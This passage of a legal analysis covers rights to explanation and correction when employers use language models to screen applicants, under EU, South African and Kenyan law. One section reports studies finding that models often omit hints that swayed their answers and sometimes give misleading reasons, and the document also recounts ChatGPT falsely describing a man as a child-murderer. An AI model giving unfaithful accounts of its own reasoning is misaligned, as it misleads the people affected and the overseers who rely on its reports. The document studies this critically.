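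After a rejection, the employer can give the applicant quite a lot, provided it kept the records:

| What the employer can disclose | What the applicant learns | What remains unknown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Her application as it reached the model | Which of her data the model had, and whether a page was missing | Which details affected the result |
| The instruction, with its criteria | What the employer wanted | Whether the model kept to it |
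| The model's name, version and settings | Which program decided, so that an expert could repeat the test | Nearly everything about her own case |
| The full output | The verdict and any stated reason | Whether that reason produced the verdict |
| Results of reruns with altered data | How much a given detail matters | Why it matters to the model |

The first four rows show which data the employer used, but they only partly show how the model used it. The CJEU requires an explanation of the principles "actually applied", whereas the instruction contains the principles the employer asked the model to apply. If the model also marked people down for a foreign surname, the instruction would not show it.

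Handing over the model would not help. If the model is available for download, the employer could send the applicant a file of several billion parameters, but that would be a clear example of the kind of formula that the CJEU considered insufficient. A reasoning model also writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and this text may run to several pages. The applicant can at least read it, but sending it without comment comes close to the detailed description of every step that the CJEU also rejected.

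The CJEU's suggestion of explaining how different data would have changed the result suits a language model better, because the employer can test it. In an invented example, the employer runs her application 100 times unchanged and 100 times with the three-year gap replaced by an ordinary job. The model rejects the original 65 times and the altered version 40 times. The gap raises the risk of rejection by about 25 percentage points, and with this many runs the true increase is plausibly between 12 and 38 points.

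She could use the result to argue that the employer should not count the gap, but it does not show that the gap cost her the interview, because the model would still have rejected her 40 times out of 100 without it. The CJEU's wording, that other data "would have led to a different result", assumes a system in which the same data always give the same result. For a language model, the employer can accurately give only a probability. The employer also learns only about the details it changes, so it would miss any effect of her postcode unless it varied the postcode.

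Trade secrets matter less here than for a credit agency. The employer wrote the instruction itself and may want to keep it from applicants who would tailor their letters to it. Under the judgment, it would have to give the instruction to the authority or the court, which would decide how much the applicant may see. The employer does not have the provider's secrets. Some providers, for example, show customers only a summary of a model's reasoning, so the employer cannot pass on the full text to anyone.

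Neither the employer nor the provider can yet reliably explain why the model gave a detail the weight it did, because there is no scorecard to consult. The model will produce a clear and courteous reason within seconds if asked, but that reason may not be accurate.

### Whether a model's account of itself is accurate

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what actually produced the answer. An unfaithful explanation may still be plausible, and it is easy to mistake for a faithful one because nobody can look up the true reason. Experimenters instead test faithfulness by changing the input and checking whether the explanation fits the change in the answer.

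#### Reasoning traces

One way to test whether a model's explanation is faithful is to ask it a multiple-choice question, then ask again with a hint that points to one of the options. If the model switches to that option, the hint presumably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation should mention it. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test on two reasoning models in 2025. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

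*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 models whose parameters are publicly available. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning text acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of cases for the worst model and 89.9% for the best. Training method and model family predicted this rate better than model size did. The models were least likely to acknowledge hints that appealed to consistency, doing so in 35.5% of such cases.

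For an employer, Young's most relevant result is that a keyword count found the acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress the acknowledgement. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and leave most things out. Either way, the sentence or two that a screening model attaches to its verdict is the least complete account available, and probably the one the applicant would get.

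These percentages are rough. Young notes that three ways of classifying the same texts gave overall rates almost 13 points apart. The planted hints are also artificial, though real job applications contain cues that should be irrelevant, such as the name of a famous university.

#### What would have changed the result

In the second kind of experiment, researchers ask a model for what the CJEU suggested. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, gave seven models simple prediction tasks, such as whether a person of a certain age and education earns more than $50,000 a year. They collected each model's answer for every combination of features, so they knew where its answers changed. Then they asked the model to alter a case so that it would have answered differently, and tested the altered case in a fresh conversation.

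With no further instructions, the models usually succeeded (97% of the time on the income task), but they made larger changes than necessary. When OpenAI's o3 had to turn a cheap house into one worth over $1.5 million, it often picked the largest house the task allowed. Similarly, telling the applicant that she would have got an interview with a doctorate and 20 more years of experience would be true but useless to her.

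When the models were asked for the smallest change that would alter their answer, their success rate on the income task fell to 36%. They mostly proposed changes that were too small. An applicant might therefore be told that a two-year gap would have been acceptable when the model would have rejected her for that too. Randomness in the models' answers does not explain the failures. When the task was reworded 50 times for one model, 91% of the failed changes failed in every version.

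Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, are more optimistic about larger models. They asked ten models, with between one billion and just over 70 billion parameters, to classify film reviews and pairs of sentences, and then to edit each text so that they would classify it differently. The share of edits that worked rose by 12 points with each doubling in model size. The larger models also tended to edit the passages that people had marked as important.

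Telling a model to identify its main reasons first and then edit the text accordingly made the edits smaller and closer to what people consider relevant, but the edits flipped the verdict less often. The explanations were therefore less accurate, even though they looked better. Employers should know this, because an employer that wants tidy reasons for its rejection emails would naturally write that kind of instruction.

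#### The best case for self-explanations

The strongest evidence in favour comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026). Its premise is that a good explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. The study tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases from seven datasets. One task was to predict from a short profile whether an employee would soon leave, which is close to the profiling that Article 22 addresses. Five other language models acted as observers. They saw the tested model's answer to one case and predicted its answer to the other, first without its explanation and then with it.

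The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

In a made-up example where observers are right 80% of the time without explanations and 86% with them, the gain is 0.06 ÷ 0.20, or 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%, so the explanations carried information about how the models decide. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the observers' mistakes.

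Most of this gain does not depend on the model knowing anything about itself. Observers still got about nine-tenths of the benefit when the explanation came from a different model that had given the same answer, so most of the help comes from a sensible guess at the reasons for such an answer. The remaining tenth appeared in all five model families, which suggests that models have some access to their own reasons, but not much.

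Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five observers predicted wrongly after reading them. The rate was around 7% for the leading commercial models. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and steering it into four women. It chose not to steer, on the stated principle of not actively intervening. When the sexes were reversed, it steered into the men, although its first explanation did not indicate that sex mattered.

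This was unusual. When the models predicted income, misleading explanations were more common when education or occupation changed, and no more common when race, sex or age did. The researchers conclude that this is mostly because the models have trouble describing how they use the most relevant facts, not because they are hiding prejudice. That is reassuring about discrimination but not about recruitment, where the model mostly assesses education and occupation.

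Providers have since released more capable models, which may explain themselves better, although the more capable commercial models in this experiment did not give clearly more faithful explanations. The experiment also used programs as observers and short lists of facts as cases. The researchers describe the measure as an average that gives no guarantee in a particular case, so it cannot assure an individual applicant that the explanation they receive is faithful.

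### Offering the model's account as the explanation

An employer that forwards the model's stated reason to the applicant claims that this reason decided her case. The CJEU requires the controller to explain the principles "actually applied", and the experiments show that the employer's claim will sometimes be false without anyone noticing. No court has considered this, but the judgment gives the applicant a good argument that a controller has not explained its decision if it only passes on the model's untested account. The controller also could not demonstrate compliance by pointing out that the model wrote the explanation.

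The timing of the explanation also matters. If the model gave its reason together with the verdict, the two at least come from the same run. If the employer opens a new conversation after she complains and asks why the model rejected her, the answer comes from a run that never made that decision. About a third of new runs would have invited her, but a model told that it rejected her will most likely give a reason anyway. The position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) similarly argues that researchers should not treat the output of a single run as definitive evidence of faithfulness.

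The same paper also cites studies in which asking models for explanations made their answers less accurate. Asking for a reason at the moment of decision may therefore change who gets rejected, so an employer should test the screening with that request included.

A wrong reason can do more harm than a vague one. If the rejection email gives "lacks recent experience" as the reason when her postcode was the deciding factor, she will use her objection to list recent experience. The reviewer may accept everything she writes and be left with no explanation for the rejection, or may look for another ground to uphold it. If the 7% rate held for recruitment, which nobody has tested, around 20 of every 300 rejected applicants would receive a reason that misleads a careful reader about how the model treats similar applications.

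People can't reliably report their own reasons either. In an experiment Nisbett and Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly preferred the pair on the far right, but almost none mentioned its position when asked why. A recruiter who writes "not a team player" may be just as mistaken about why they rejected a candidate. But Article 15(1)(h) was written for automated decisions, and an employer that could have checked the model's explanation by rerunning the model has less excuse than the recruiter.

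The applicant should still receive the model's text, which is her personal data. Arthur Cox expects that a controller may have to hand over data it has generated about someone, such as a credit profile. The employer can send the model's text, labelled as what the model wrote, with the criteria and the results of reruns. She can then point out any contradictions between the text and her CV or the reruns.

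It is uncertain whether that package satisfies Article 15(1)(h). On a strict reading, a controller that cannot say which factors were decisive must not let the system decide. Hamburg's commissioner, Thomas Fuchs, came close to this reading when he announced the credit card fine. He said that an organisation whose software makes decisions about people must be able to explain the main reasons understandably, and he mentioned the growing use of artificial intelligence. On a more lenient reading, "procedure and principles" allows an honest account of the system's tendencies. The strict reading fits the purpose of the right better, since a tendency is hard to contest. But the CJEU has ruled only on a credit score, and it left controllers some choice about how to explain decisions.

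An employer can avoid much of the problem by using the model only to fill in a form from each application. The form records whether the applicant has a forklift licence, how many years they have worked in a warehouse and which languages they speak. A fixed rule then determines from the form whether the applicant is invited or rejected. The employer can tell every applicant the rule in advance and tell each rejected person which entry failed it. Young describes a similar research method by Lyu and colleagues, in which a model translates a question into a program whose steps anyone can check.

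The model may still overlook a licence on page three, but the applicant can spot this factual mistake and prove it with a copy of the licence. The method works poorly for qualities such as motivation, which the model would again have to judge in an unexplained way. Employers often want a language model to judge such qualities.

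## Rights that remain when a person decides

The recruiter in case B might read all 400 applications, weigh each score against what she has read and overrule the model when she disagrees. If that counts as meaningful human involvement, Article 22 does not apply, and the employer does not have to explain the model's logic under Article 15(1)(h). The rest of the GDPR still applies, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *GDPR and the AI Act interplay* notes that it can cover an AI system's outputs as well as its inputs. A rejected applicant can use these remaining rights if the model's text is about her, without showing that the model made a decision or that anybody relied on it.

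### Seeing what the model wrote

Under Article 15 she can ask the employer whether it holds data about her and get a copy. She doesn't have to give a reason, and the first copy is free. In case B the copy should include the score and any comment the model added, and in case C the summary. The CJEU similarly held in *Nowak* (2017) that an examiner's comments on an exam paper are the candidate's personal data.

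A score of four out of ten means little on its own. In *F.F. v Österreichische Datenschutzbehörde* (2023), the CJEU required a copy of a person's data to be faithful and intelligible, with extracts from the surrounding documents where she needs them to exercise her rights. The employer's instruction to the model is not about her, but she can argue from this judgment that she needs to see the scoring scale and criteria in it.

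The request may also be how she learns that a model was used. The employer has to tell her who received her data. In another 2023 judgment, about the Austrian postal service, the CJEU held that people can normally insist on the recipients' names instead of categories such as "IT service providers". A company that runs the model on the employer's behalf is a recipient, so its name should appear in the reply.

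A job applicant who requests her data gets only what the employer still has. If the recruiter read a summary on screen and closed the window, there may be nothing to copy. Public offices can invoke *YS and Others* (2014), in which the CJEU held that the facts about a person in an immigration official's memo are personal data but the legal analysis is not. A benefits office could hand over the facts a model extracted from a claim and withhold the model's paragraph on whether a late claim was excusable, unless national rules on access to files require otherwise.

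### Correcting it

Article 16 lets her have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed, if necessary by adding a statement of her own. This works well against factual mistakes. If the summary in case C omits her forklift certificate, she will notice at once because she knows her own CV.

The right to correction works badly against evaluations. Under the *Nowak* judgment, a candidate cannot use it to improve wrong answers. The court's examples of inaccuracy were mixed-up exam scripts and comments that failed to record what the examiner really thought. By the same reasoning, an employer can say that a score of "four out of ten" is accurate because the model did produce it. The person evaluated can challenge a false fact behind the score or attach a reply to a comment such as "probably impatient with routine work", but cannot demand a higher score.

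Article 16 also does not oblige the employer to reconsider its decision after correcting the file. A sensible employer that finds it rejected her over a false statement will do so anyway, but Article 22(3) would have given her a right to contest the result.

Article 18 is more useful if she acts early. She can require the employer to restrict the data while it checks a disputed fact. The employer may then store the summary but generally may not use it, which would take it out of the selection. In practice she will rarely see the summary in time, because the employer has a month to answer her access request.

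### Objecting to the model

Article 21 lets a person object, on grounds relating to her particular situation, to processing that a controller bases on its legitimate interests or on a public task. The controller must then stop unless it shows compelling grounds that override her interests. The applicant with the three-year career gap could object to the model, explain that she was caring for her father, and ask the recruiter to read her application without a score. Saving the recruiter five minutes is not obviously a compelling ground for refusing her request.

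The employer's best answer is that its legal basis is the applicant's request to be considered for a contract, which Article 21 does not cover, rather than legitimate interests. That justifies reading her application, but it is much less convincing for using the model, which is hardly "necessary" for the contract when a recruiter reads everything herself.

A successful objection would give her something close to what Article 22 gives, a person who judges her application without the model. But she has to object before the recruiter sees the output, so she has to know about the model beforehand. The employer must draw her attention to the right to object by the time it first contacts her. A privacy notice that mentions only "digital tools" will not prompt many people to object.

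### Duties that do not depend on a request

The fairness and accuracy principles in Article 5 of the GDPR bind the employer whether or not anyone complains. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, Italy's authority fined the delivery companies Foodinho and Deliveroo for failing to verify the accuracy of their automated rider management and the data behind it, although Article 22(3) does not explicitly require such checks. Those systems managed riders automatically, but the principles apply whether or not a decision is automated. If an employer's model scores the same letter four and then seven, the employer has an accuracy problem even if a person reads both scores.

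An applicant cannot enforce a data protection principle as directly as she can request a copy of her data. She can complain to the supervisory authority or sue for compensation under Article 82, for which the CJEU requires proof of actual damage as well as a breach. The employer will reply that its recruiter made an independent judgment and would have rejected the applicant anyway. Better human review therefore makes it harder for her to show that a bad score caused any damage.

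Article 35 requires a controller to carry out an impact assessment before it starts processing that is likely to create a high risk for people. Its examples include a systematic and extensive evaluation of people, using automated processing, on which decisions with serious effects are "based". The example does not say "based solely", and the Article 29 Working Party took this to mean that the duty also covers decisions with human involvement. Ranking 400 applicants probably requires an assessment, especially if it uses a new technology.

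The assessment must describe the processing, examine whether it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and the measures against them. If a high risk remains, the employer must consult the supervisory authority before processing begins. For a language model, the assessment should cover questions such as how often the model invents qualifications or how it treats career gaps. The applicant has no right to read the document, and a careless employer can rely on a poor assessment for years. But an authority can easily check whether one exists and when the employer wrote it. An office that began ranking applicants with its translation tool without planning to will not have one, and proving that takes far less work than proving that a recruiter only pretended to review the output.

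### False statements that decided nothing

The privacy group noyb has tested the accuracy principle against a model provider in two complaints about ChatGPT.

In the first, from April 2024, ChatGPT repeatedly gave a public figure the wrong date of birth when he asked for his own, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's ChatGPT targeted in Austrian privacy complaint* (2024). The complaint relied on accuracy and the right of access. noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can't correct it* (2024) reports that OpenAI said it could not correct the information or say where the data came from or what ChatGPT stored about a person. OpenAI called factual accuracy "an area of active research". noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* records that the Austrian authority decided in September 2024 that it did not have sole authority over the case, and that a complaints unit at Ireland's Data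 Protection Commission (DPC) had the case by January 2025. noyb's *Artificial Intelligence*, a list of its cases, still showed it as pending after two years and five months.

The second complaint, which noyb filed with the Norwegian authority on 20 March 2025, is much graver. A Norwegian man with no public role asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and received a 21-year sentence. He has never been accused of a crime. The answer did get his home town and the number and sex of his children right, and the age difference between the boys was close to the true one, according to noyb's *Complaint* (2025).

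The complaint relies on the accuracy principle alone. It asks the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune its model to give accurate results about him, to restrict the use of his data in the meantime, and to consider a fine. When he first complained to OpenAI, it sent him a template reply. The BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children* reports that OpenAI said publicly that the case concerns an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it has since updated its models. noyb concedes that web search makes a repetition less likely, but objects that the old conversation still exists.

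noyb filed against OpenAI's American company, arguing that the Dublin office was a sales operation with no real say over the model. This did not keep the case in Norway. The DPC had become lead authority by the end of June 2025, and noyb's case page still listed the complaint as pending 20 months after filing, in about November 2026.

Neither complaint mentions Article 22, and neither could have succeeded under it. Nobody refused the first man anything because of a wrong birthday, and there is no sign that anyone but the second man read the murder story, let alone acted on it. The accuracy principle applies as soon as a controller processes false data about an identifiable person, even if nobody reads the data or bases a decision on it. The prospective tenant whom a chatbot falsely described as a convicted fraudster could therefore complain about the provider without showing that the landlord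 relied on the answer.

OpenAI can argue that Article 5 requires only "every reasonable step", judged by the purpose of the processing, and that it warns users about mistakes. The EDPB's ChatGPT taskforce wrote in 2024 that such warnings help but are not enough to comply with the accuracy principle. A more basic objection is that an invented sentence may not be personal data. Jansen and Meyerdierks, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (2026), treat this as the first question to settle and suggest that the answer depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional. By that test, the Norwegian answer, which included a real name, town and family, looks like personal data, while an obviously comic story about the same man might not. No authority has yet ruled on either complaint.

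A third complaint, which ended in a settlement, shows what a person can obtain from a provider through the rights of access and objection. In June 2023 someone in the Netherlands asked OpenAI for a copy of all personal data used to train its models, and whether it considered any of its processing to fall under Article 22. The Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025) lists what OpenAI supplied 16 months later, after the Commission had written to the company. The list includes a copy of the data OpenAI held and information about training and recipients, but no answer about Article 22.

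OpenAI explained that its training data have no index by person. It can search them for a verified identifier such as an email address, but such a search would not find every passage about someone. It searched for this person's address and found nothing. In response to the objection, it promised to filter the person's verified data out of future training runs and not to train on the account's content. The complainant sent nothing further, and the DPC treated the matter as settled.

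That result would not have helped the Norwegian. Filtering future training data does not change existing models, and Jansen and Meyerdierks point out that a hallucination is new information, not a copy of a mistake in the training data. A job applicant has an easier task against the employer than either man has against OpenAI, because she is trying to correct one sentence in one file.

### A right to an explanation without "solely"

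None of these rights gives the applicant in case B the reasons for her rejection. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, the 2024 regulation that sorts AI systems by risk, is meant to. It has four conditions:

- The deployer took a decision about the person.
- It did so "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act.
- The decision has legal effects or similarly significant ones.
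- The person considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

The deployer must then give her "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The decision need not be solely automated, so a recruiter's review of every file does not exclude case B from the article. The last condition is easy to meet because it depends on the applicant's own view.

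Annex III covers systems for recruiting and selecting people, such as those that filter applications or evaluate candidates, and systems for credit checks and decisions on public benefits. Article 86 excludes the annex's entry on critical infrastructure, such as the supply of water and electricity. It also doesn't cover products like medical devices, which the Act regulates through a different annex, and other laws may restrict it. Article 86 does not apply where EU law already provides the same right, so in case A the applicant would use Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, as the CJEU interpreted it in *Dun & Bradstreet*. Private users are not deployers under the Act, so the man who asked a chatbot about his sister's reliability owes her nothing under Article 86 either.

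The decision is easier for the employer to explain than in case A, because its main elements are largely the recruiter's own reasons. The recruiter can write that the applicant lacked a licence, that the model scored the applicant four out of ten, and that the score only set the order in which she read the applications. But in the experiments on biased recommendations, people followed advice they said they distrusted, so a recruiter may sincerely describe the score as a minor factor when it settled the case. The employer has a motive to encourage that description, because admitting that the score was decisive would give the applicant evidence that the decision falls under Article 22 after all.

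Enforcement of Article 86 looks weak because the article is not on the Act's list of breaches that carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. Penalties for ignoring it therefore depend on national law.

### General-purpose models in high-risk uses

Under the Act, a system's classification depends on its "intended purpose", which the provider sets in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. Ranking job applicants is not a stated purpose of a general chatbot, so an employer who used one for this might argue that no high-risk system was involved.

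The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) largely reject this argument. If a provider presents a system as useful for practically anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission treats those uses as part of the intended purpose. A sentence in the terms of service does not exclude them if the provider's examples and marketing invite them. OpenAI's policy allows uses in hiring if a human reviews the decisions, so under the draft's reasoning, it is hard to argue that screening applicants falls outside the intended purpose. Arthur Cox notes in its summary that adding a human reviewer does not change the classification.

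If the provider really has excluded such uses, Article 25 may apply. A deployer that changes the intended purpose of a general-purpose system in a way that makes the system high-risk takes on the provider's duties, including documentation and risk management. The deployer may have to meet these duties without the original provider's help, because the 2026 amendments remove that provider's duty to cooperate if it clearly specified that its system was not to become high-risk.

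It is less clear whether a recruiter who pastes forty applications into a chatbot has changed the chatbot's intended purpose or misused it. The Act distinguishes misuse from intended purpose, and if a court treats this as misuse, the applicants may have no claim under Article 86. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, and its draft guidelines on classification are not binding.

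In case C, the employer could also argue that summarising is only a preparatory task. The Act exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they only perform such a task, and its preamble mentions file handling and document translation. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, so the dispute would depend on whether choosing what to say about an applicant counts as evaluating her, the same question that made case C doubtful under Article 22. Agents are less likely to qualify for the exemption under the draft because, according to the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, several components that together influence such a decision count as one system.

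### Telling people, and when the rules start

Article 26(11) requires deployers of Annex III systems that make or help make decisions about people to tell those people that they are subject to the system's use. Covering systems that only help make decisions matters most for cases B and C, where no other rule clearly requires the employer to mention the model. According to the preamble, the notice should also mention the right to an explanation. An applicant who receives the notice early enough could also object under the GDPR before the recruiter sees a score.

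The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules on high-risk systems in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the AI Act. Those rules, including Article 26, now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027.

The amendments left Chapter IX of the AI Act on its original timetable, so Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But it gives rights only against decisions based on a "high-risk" system, and the amendments postponed Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk. The stronger reading is that no system is legally high-risk until Article 6 applies, so Article 86 would take practical effect on 2 December 2027. An applicant could argue instead that the list in Annex III is enough by itself and that the legislators could have postponed Article 86 if they had wanted to. No court seems to have considered the point.

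The Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already on the market or in service before that date only if the design later changes significantly. Under the amending regulation's preamble, a system qualifies for this exemption if one unit of the same type and model was on the market before that date.

| System an employer or office uses | When Article 86 has practical effect |
| --- | --- |
| New recruitment system, first marketed after 2 December 2027 | From its first use |
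| Recruitment system marketed earlier, design unchanged | Not until a significant change |
| Older system intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Many screening products will probably lose this protection quickly because providers often replace language models, though nobody has settled whether a new model version is a significant change of design. An employer that keeps the old version can reproduce a contested score, which helps the applicant under the GDPR, but keeping that version may also prevent her from obtaining an explanation under the AI Act.

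## The South African and Kenyan rights

South Africa and Kenya have no AI Act, so a job applicant in Johannesburg or Nairobi has to rely mainly on data protection law. This is usual in Africa. Davis and Trott (2024), in *The regulation of artificial intelligence through data protection laws*, found that few African states had adopted rules on AI itself, while 30 of the continent's data protection laws and drafts contained a provision on automated decisions. The South African and Kenyan provisions look much like Article 22, but small differences in wording can decide a case about a language model.

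### Section 71 in South Africa

South Africa's Protection of Personal Information Act, known as POPIA, dates from 2013, and organisations have had to comply with it since July 2021. Its section 71, which Acts Online's *Protection of Personal Information Act, 2013* (2013) reprints, prohibits a decision about a data subject if all of the following are true:

- The decision has legal consequences for the data subject or affects them "to a substantial degree".
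- It rests solely on the automated processing of personal information.
- The processing is "intended to provide a profile" of the data subject, for example of their performance at work, creditworthiness, reliability, location, health, personal preferences or conduct.

There are two exceptions. An organisation may automate a decision "in connection with the conclusion or execution of a contract" if it has met the person's request under the contract or taken appropriate measures to protect the person's legitimate interests. It may also automate a decision under a law or code of conduct that specifies such measures, but consent is not an exception.

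In case A, this contract exception is much easier to use than the European one. A European employer has to show that the automated decision is necessary for the contract, whereas in South Africa the decision only has to be connected with it. Choosing whom to hire is part of concluding an employment contract in any ordinary sense, although the applicant could argue that a rejection prevents a contract and so is not connected with concluding one.

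She did not get what she asked for, so the employer needs to have the appropriate measures in place. Subsection (3) requires it to let her make representations about the decision and to give her "sufficient information about the underlying logic" to do so.

The subsection does not require a human to read her representations. An employer could paste her explanation about caring for her father into the same model and ask it to decide again. The result would be another automated decision, on which she could make further representations, and a human might never consider her case. A court could prevent this by holding that such measures do not protect her legitimate interests. The text of the GDPR and the Kenyan act already rules this out.

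Section 5 of POPIA describes the protection in section 71 as a right, which raises the question of whether an organisation may automate decisions until somebody objects. Novazi (2025), in *Automated Decision-Making and the Right to an Explanation Under POPIA*, argues that section 71 is a prohibition, because people cannot object to a process they do not know about. The wording supports this, since section 71 provides that a data subject "may not be subject to" such a decision and does not mention an objection.

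Section 71 protects companies as well as people, which neither the GDPR nor the Kenyan act does. Its wording covers decisions that affect "him, her or it" and profiles of "its" creditworthiness or reliability. If a retailer uses a model to read bids for a cleaning contract, and the model rejects a small firm as unreliable without anyone opening its bid, the firm itself can rely on section 71. In Europe or Kenya, only an individual whose data were in the bid could complain, and the retailer would answer that the decision was not about that person.

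The paragraph that requires an explanation of the logic refers to information relating to "him or her", so a literal reader might deny companies such as the cleaning firm an explanation. This is probably a drafting error, because the same paragraph grants the explanation to "a data subject".

### Whether a model's output is a profile

Section 71 is narrower than Article 22 in one respect, because it covers only processing intended to provide a profile. If a hotel's AI agent cancels forty bookings after a burst pipe, section 71 does not apply, because the agent has not profiled any guest.

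POPIA does not define a profile, as Davis and Trott point out. The law firm Webber Wentzel's note *Artificial Intelligence has POPIA implications* applies the section to an AI system that determines a loan applicant's creditworthiness from past repayments, income and debts. This case is easy because the bank uses the system to assess borrowers and the statute lists creditworthiness. A general-purpose model produces text for any purpose, and its output can be read in two ways.

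On a narrow reading, a profile is a description of a person that an organisation sets out to obtain, such as a rating or a file on their habits. *Data subjects, aka humans, deserve over-sight by humans* (2019), an opinion article in BusinessLIVE, gives this reading some support because it treats the creation of the profile as the danger that led to the prohibition. The employer in case A only wants fewer applications to deal with, and a model that answers "reject" gives it no description of the applicant.

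On a broad reading, processing provides a profile whenever it evaluates a person on matters like those in the statutory list. The relevant intention is that of the organisation instructing the model, regardless of why the provider built it. An employer that asks a model which applicants would do the job well intends to obtain an assessment of their performance at work, which is the first item on the list.

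The broad reading seems better for case A, because otherwise an employer could avoid the section by telling the model to output one word and leave out its assessment. Even on the broad reading, an instruction to reject everyone without a forklift licence checks a single fact, which is hardly a profile. The agent that dropped every applicant without a local postcode is a harder case. Location is on the list, but one line of an address is not much of a profile either. The applicant would have a stronger case if she could show that the agent used the postcode to predict whether she could manage early shifts, but the evidence for that might be only in the agent's log.

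The scores in case B are probably a profile on both readings, because a credit score is also a single number and the statute is plainly meant to cover assessments of creditworthiness. The dispute would therefore be about the recruiter's role.

A one-page summary of someone's career is also a profile in ordinary English, and the statutory list includes facts such as location as well as judgements. The summary in case C may therefore meet this condition more easily than it meets the European idea of an evaluation. This helps the applicant little, because a recruiter still makes the decision. It also shows a weakness in the narrow reading, which would exclude case A, where the machine decides alone, but include summaries and scores that go to a person.

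### The human role and the size of the effect

POPIA does not define "solely" either. Davis and Trott consider it unclear whether a decision complies if a person reviews and confirms it afterwards. Novazi warns that organisations could add someone who merely approves the output, and looks to the European test of meaningful involvement for an answer. A South African court could treat the SCHUFA judgment as persuasive but would not be bound by it.

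No South African court had interpreted "to a substantial degree" when Novazi wrote. Novazi would include decisions about jobs, credit and social benefits and exclude minor ones such as shopping recommendations. It is also unclear whether courts would judge the impact by the affected person's own view or by an outside standard. A rejected job applicant should succeed on either test, but the choice of test matters when a chatbot account is wrongly restricted, because one user may barely notice and another may need the account for work.

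### The South African debate on explanations

Novazi finds no explicit right to an explanation in POPIA and describes two ways to infer one. The first combines the safeguards in section 71(3) with the act's general duties to keep information accurate, document how it is processed and notify people. The second relies on the duty to provide "sufficient information about the underlying logic". A narrow reading of that duty would require only a general description of how the system works. Novazi prefers an explanation of the specific decision, as the CJEU required in *Dun & Bradstreet*, and recommends that legislators add an express right and independent audits.

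The existing text gives the applicant a good argument for the specific explanation. Section 71(3) expressly requires enough information to enable her to make representations, whereas the CJEU had to infer from other articles that the information is meant to let a person contest the decision. A notice that "an AI system assesses suitability" gives her nothing to argue about. With a language model, the employer would probably have to give her at least the instruction, the output, and whatever it knows about how the model treats details like hers.

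The duty to explain is weak because it is only a condition for using the contract exception, and section 71 gives the person affected no separate claim to the information. An employer that refuses to explain has broken the prohibition, so she can complain about the decision, but she may have to do so without knowing the reasons. If a law or code of conduct authorises the decision, she gets only the measures that law or code specifies.

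She also has to know that the decision was automated. Davis and Trott find no duty in POPIA to tell people this, and conclude that the omission makes the right ineffective. Novazi reads the general duties to notify people as covering automated decisions, though section 71 itself contains no duty to notify. According to Davis and Trott, Benin's law obliges organisations to tell people that an automated decision has occurred and provides for a public list of automated procedures.

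An applicant who requests access to find out may not get a useful answer. Davis and Trott cite a 2022 study by ALT Advisory, where Trott works, in which some of the largest companies could not answer meaningfully when people asked how they used personal information in automated processing. An applicant might also invoke section 32 of the constitution, which Novazi discusses as a basis for explanations. This section gives everyone access to information that another person holds if they need it to exercise or protect a right. It applies whether or not the decision was automated, so it could help in cases B and C, but the applicant would have to identify the right at stake, such as equality.

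### What the Information Regulator has done

Pansy Tlakula, who chairs the Information Regulator, South Africa's supervisory authority, told a webinar in May 2026 that POPIA should remain the backbone of AI regulation, according to Juta's *POPIA and AI* (2026). She named profiling and opaque decisions among the risks. She also used South Africa's withdrawn draft AI policy as a warning, because it reportedly cited fictitious authorities generated by an AI system.

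Tlakula said in September that the lack of a national AI policy makes AI "a free for all" (Mzekandaba, 2026, *InfoReg unpacks regulatory complexities posed by AI*). Her colleague Tshepo Boikanyo objected that AI models often retain personal information for longer than its purpose allows. These remarks concern generative AI, at least in part, but they are about how developers and organisations handle data. Neither report contains an interpretation of section 71 or a view on a model that advises a recruiter.

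The Regulator may not be the body to provide one. Sizwe Snail ka Mtuze, one of its first members, argued in November that a separate AI institute should regulate AI and work with the Regulator where personal data are involved (Mzekandaba (2026), in *InfoReg must not be AI regulator, says ex-member*). The Regulator's recent enforcement has concerned more familiar problems, such as a R1 million fine on First National Bank after an incident that compromised clients' data (Tredger (2026), in *SA's data legislation advancing but gaps remain*). The law firm Werksmans (2026) highlights forthcoming guidance on transfers abroad and "gated access" sites.

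Two web searches and one news search on section 71 and the Regulator found no judgment or enforcement decision under the section, whether about language models or anything else. The searches did not cover court databases, so a judgment may exist. The readings of the profile condition above are therefore arguments from the section's text and from European cases.

### Section 35 in Kenya

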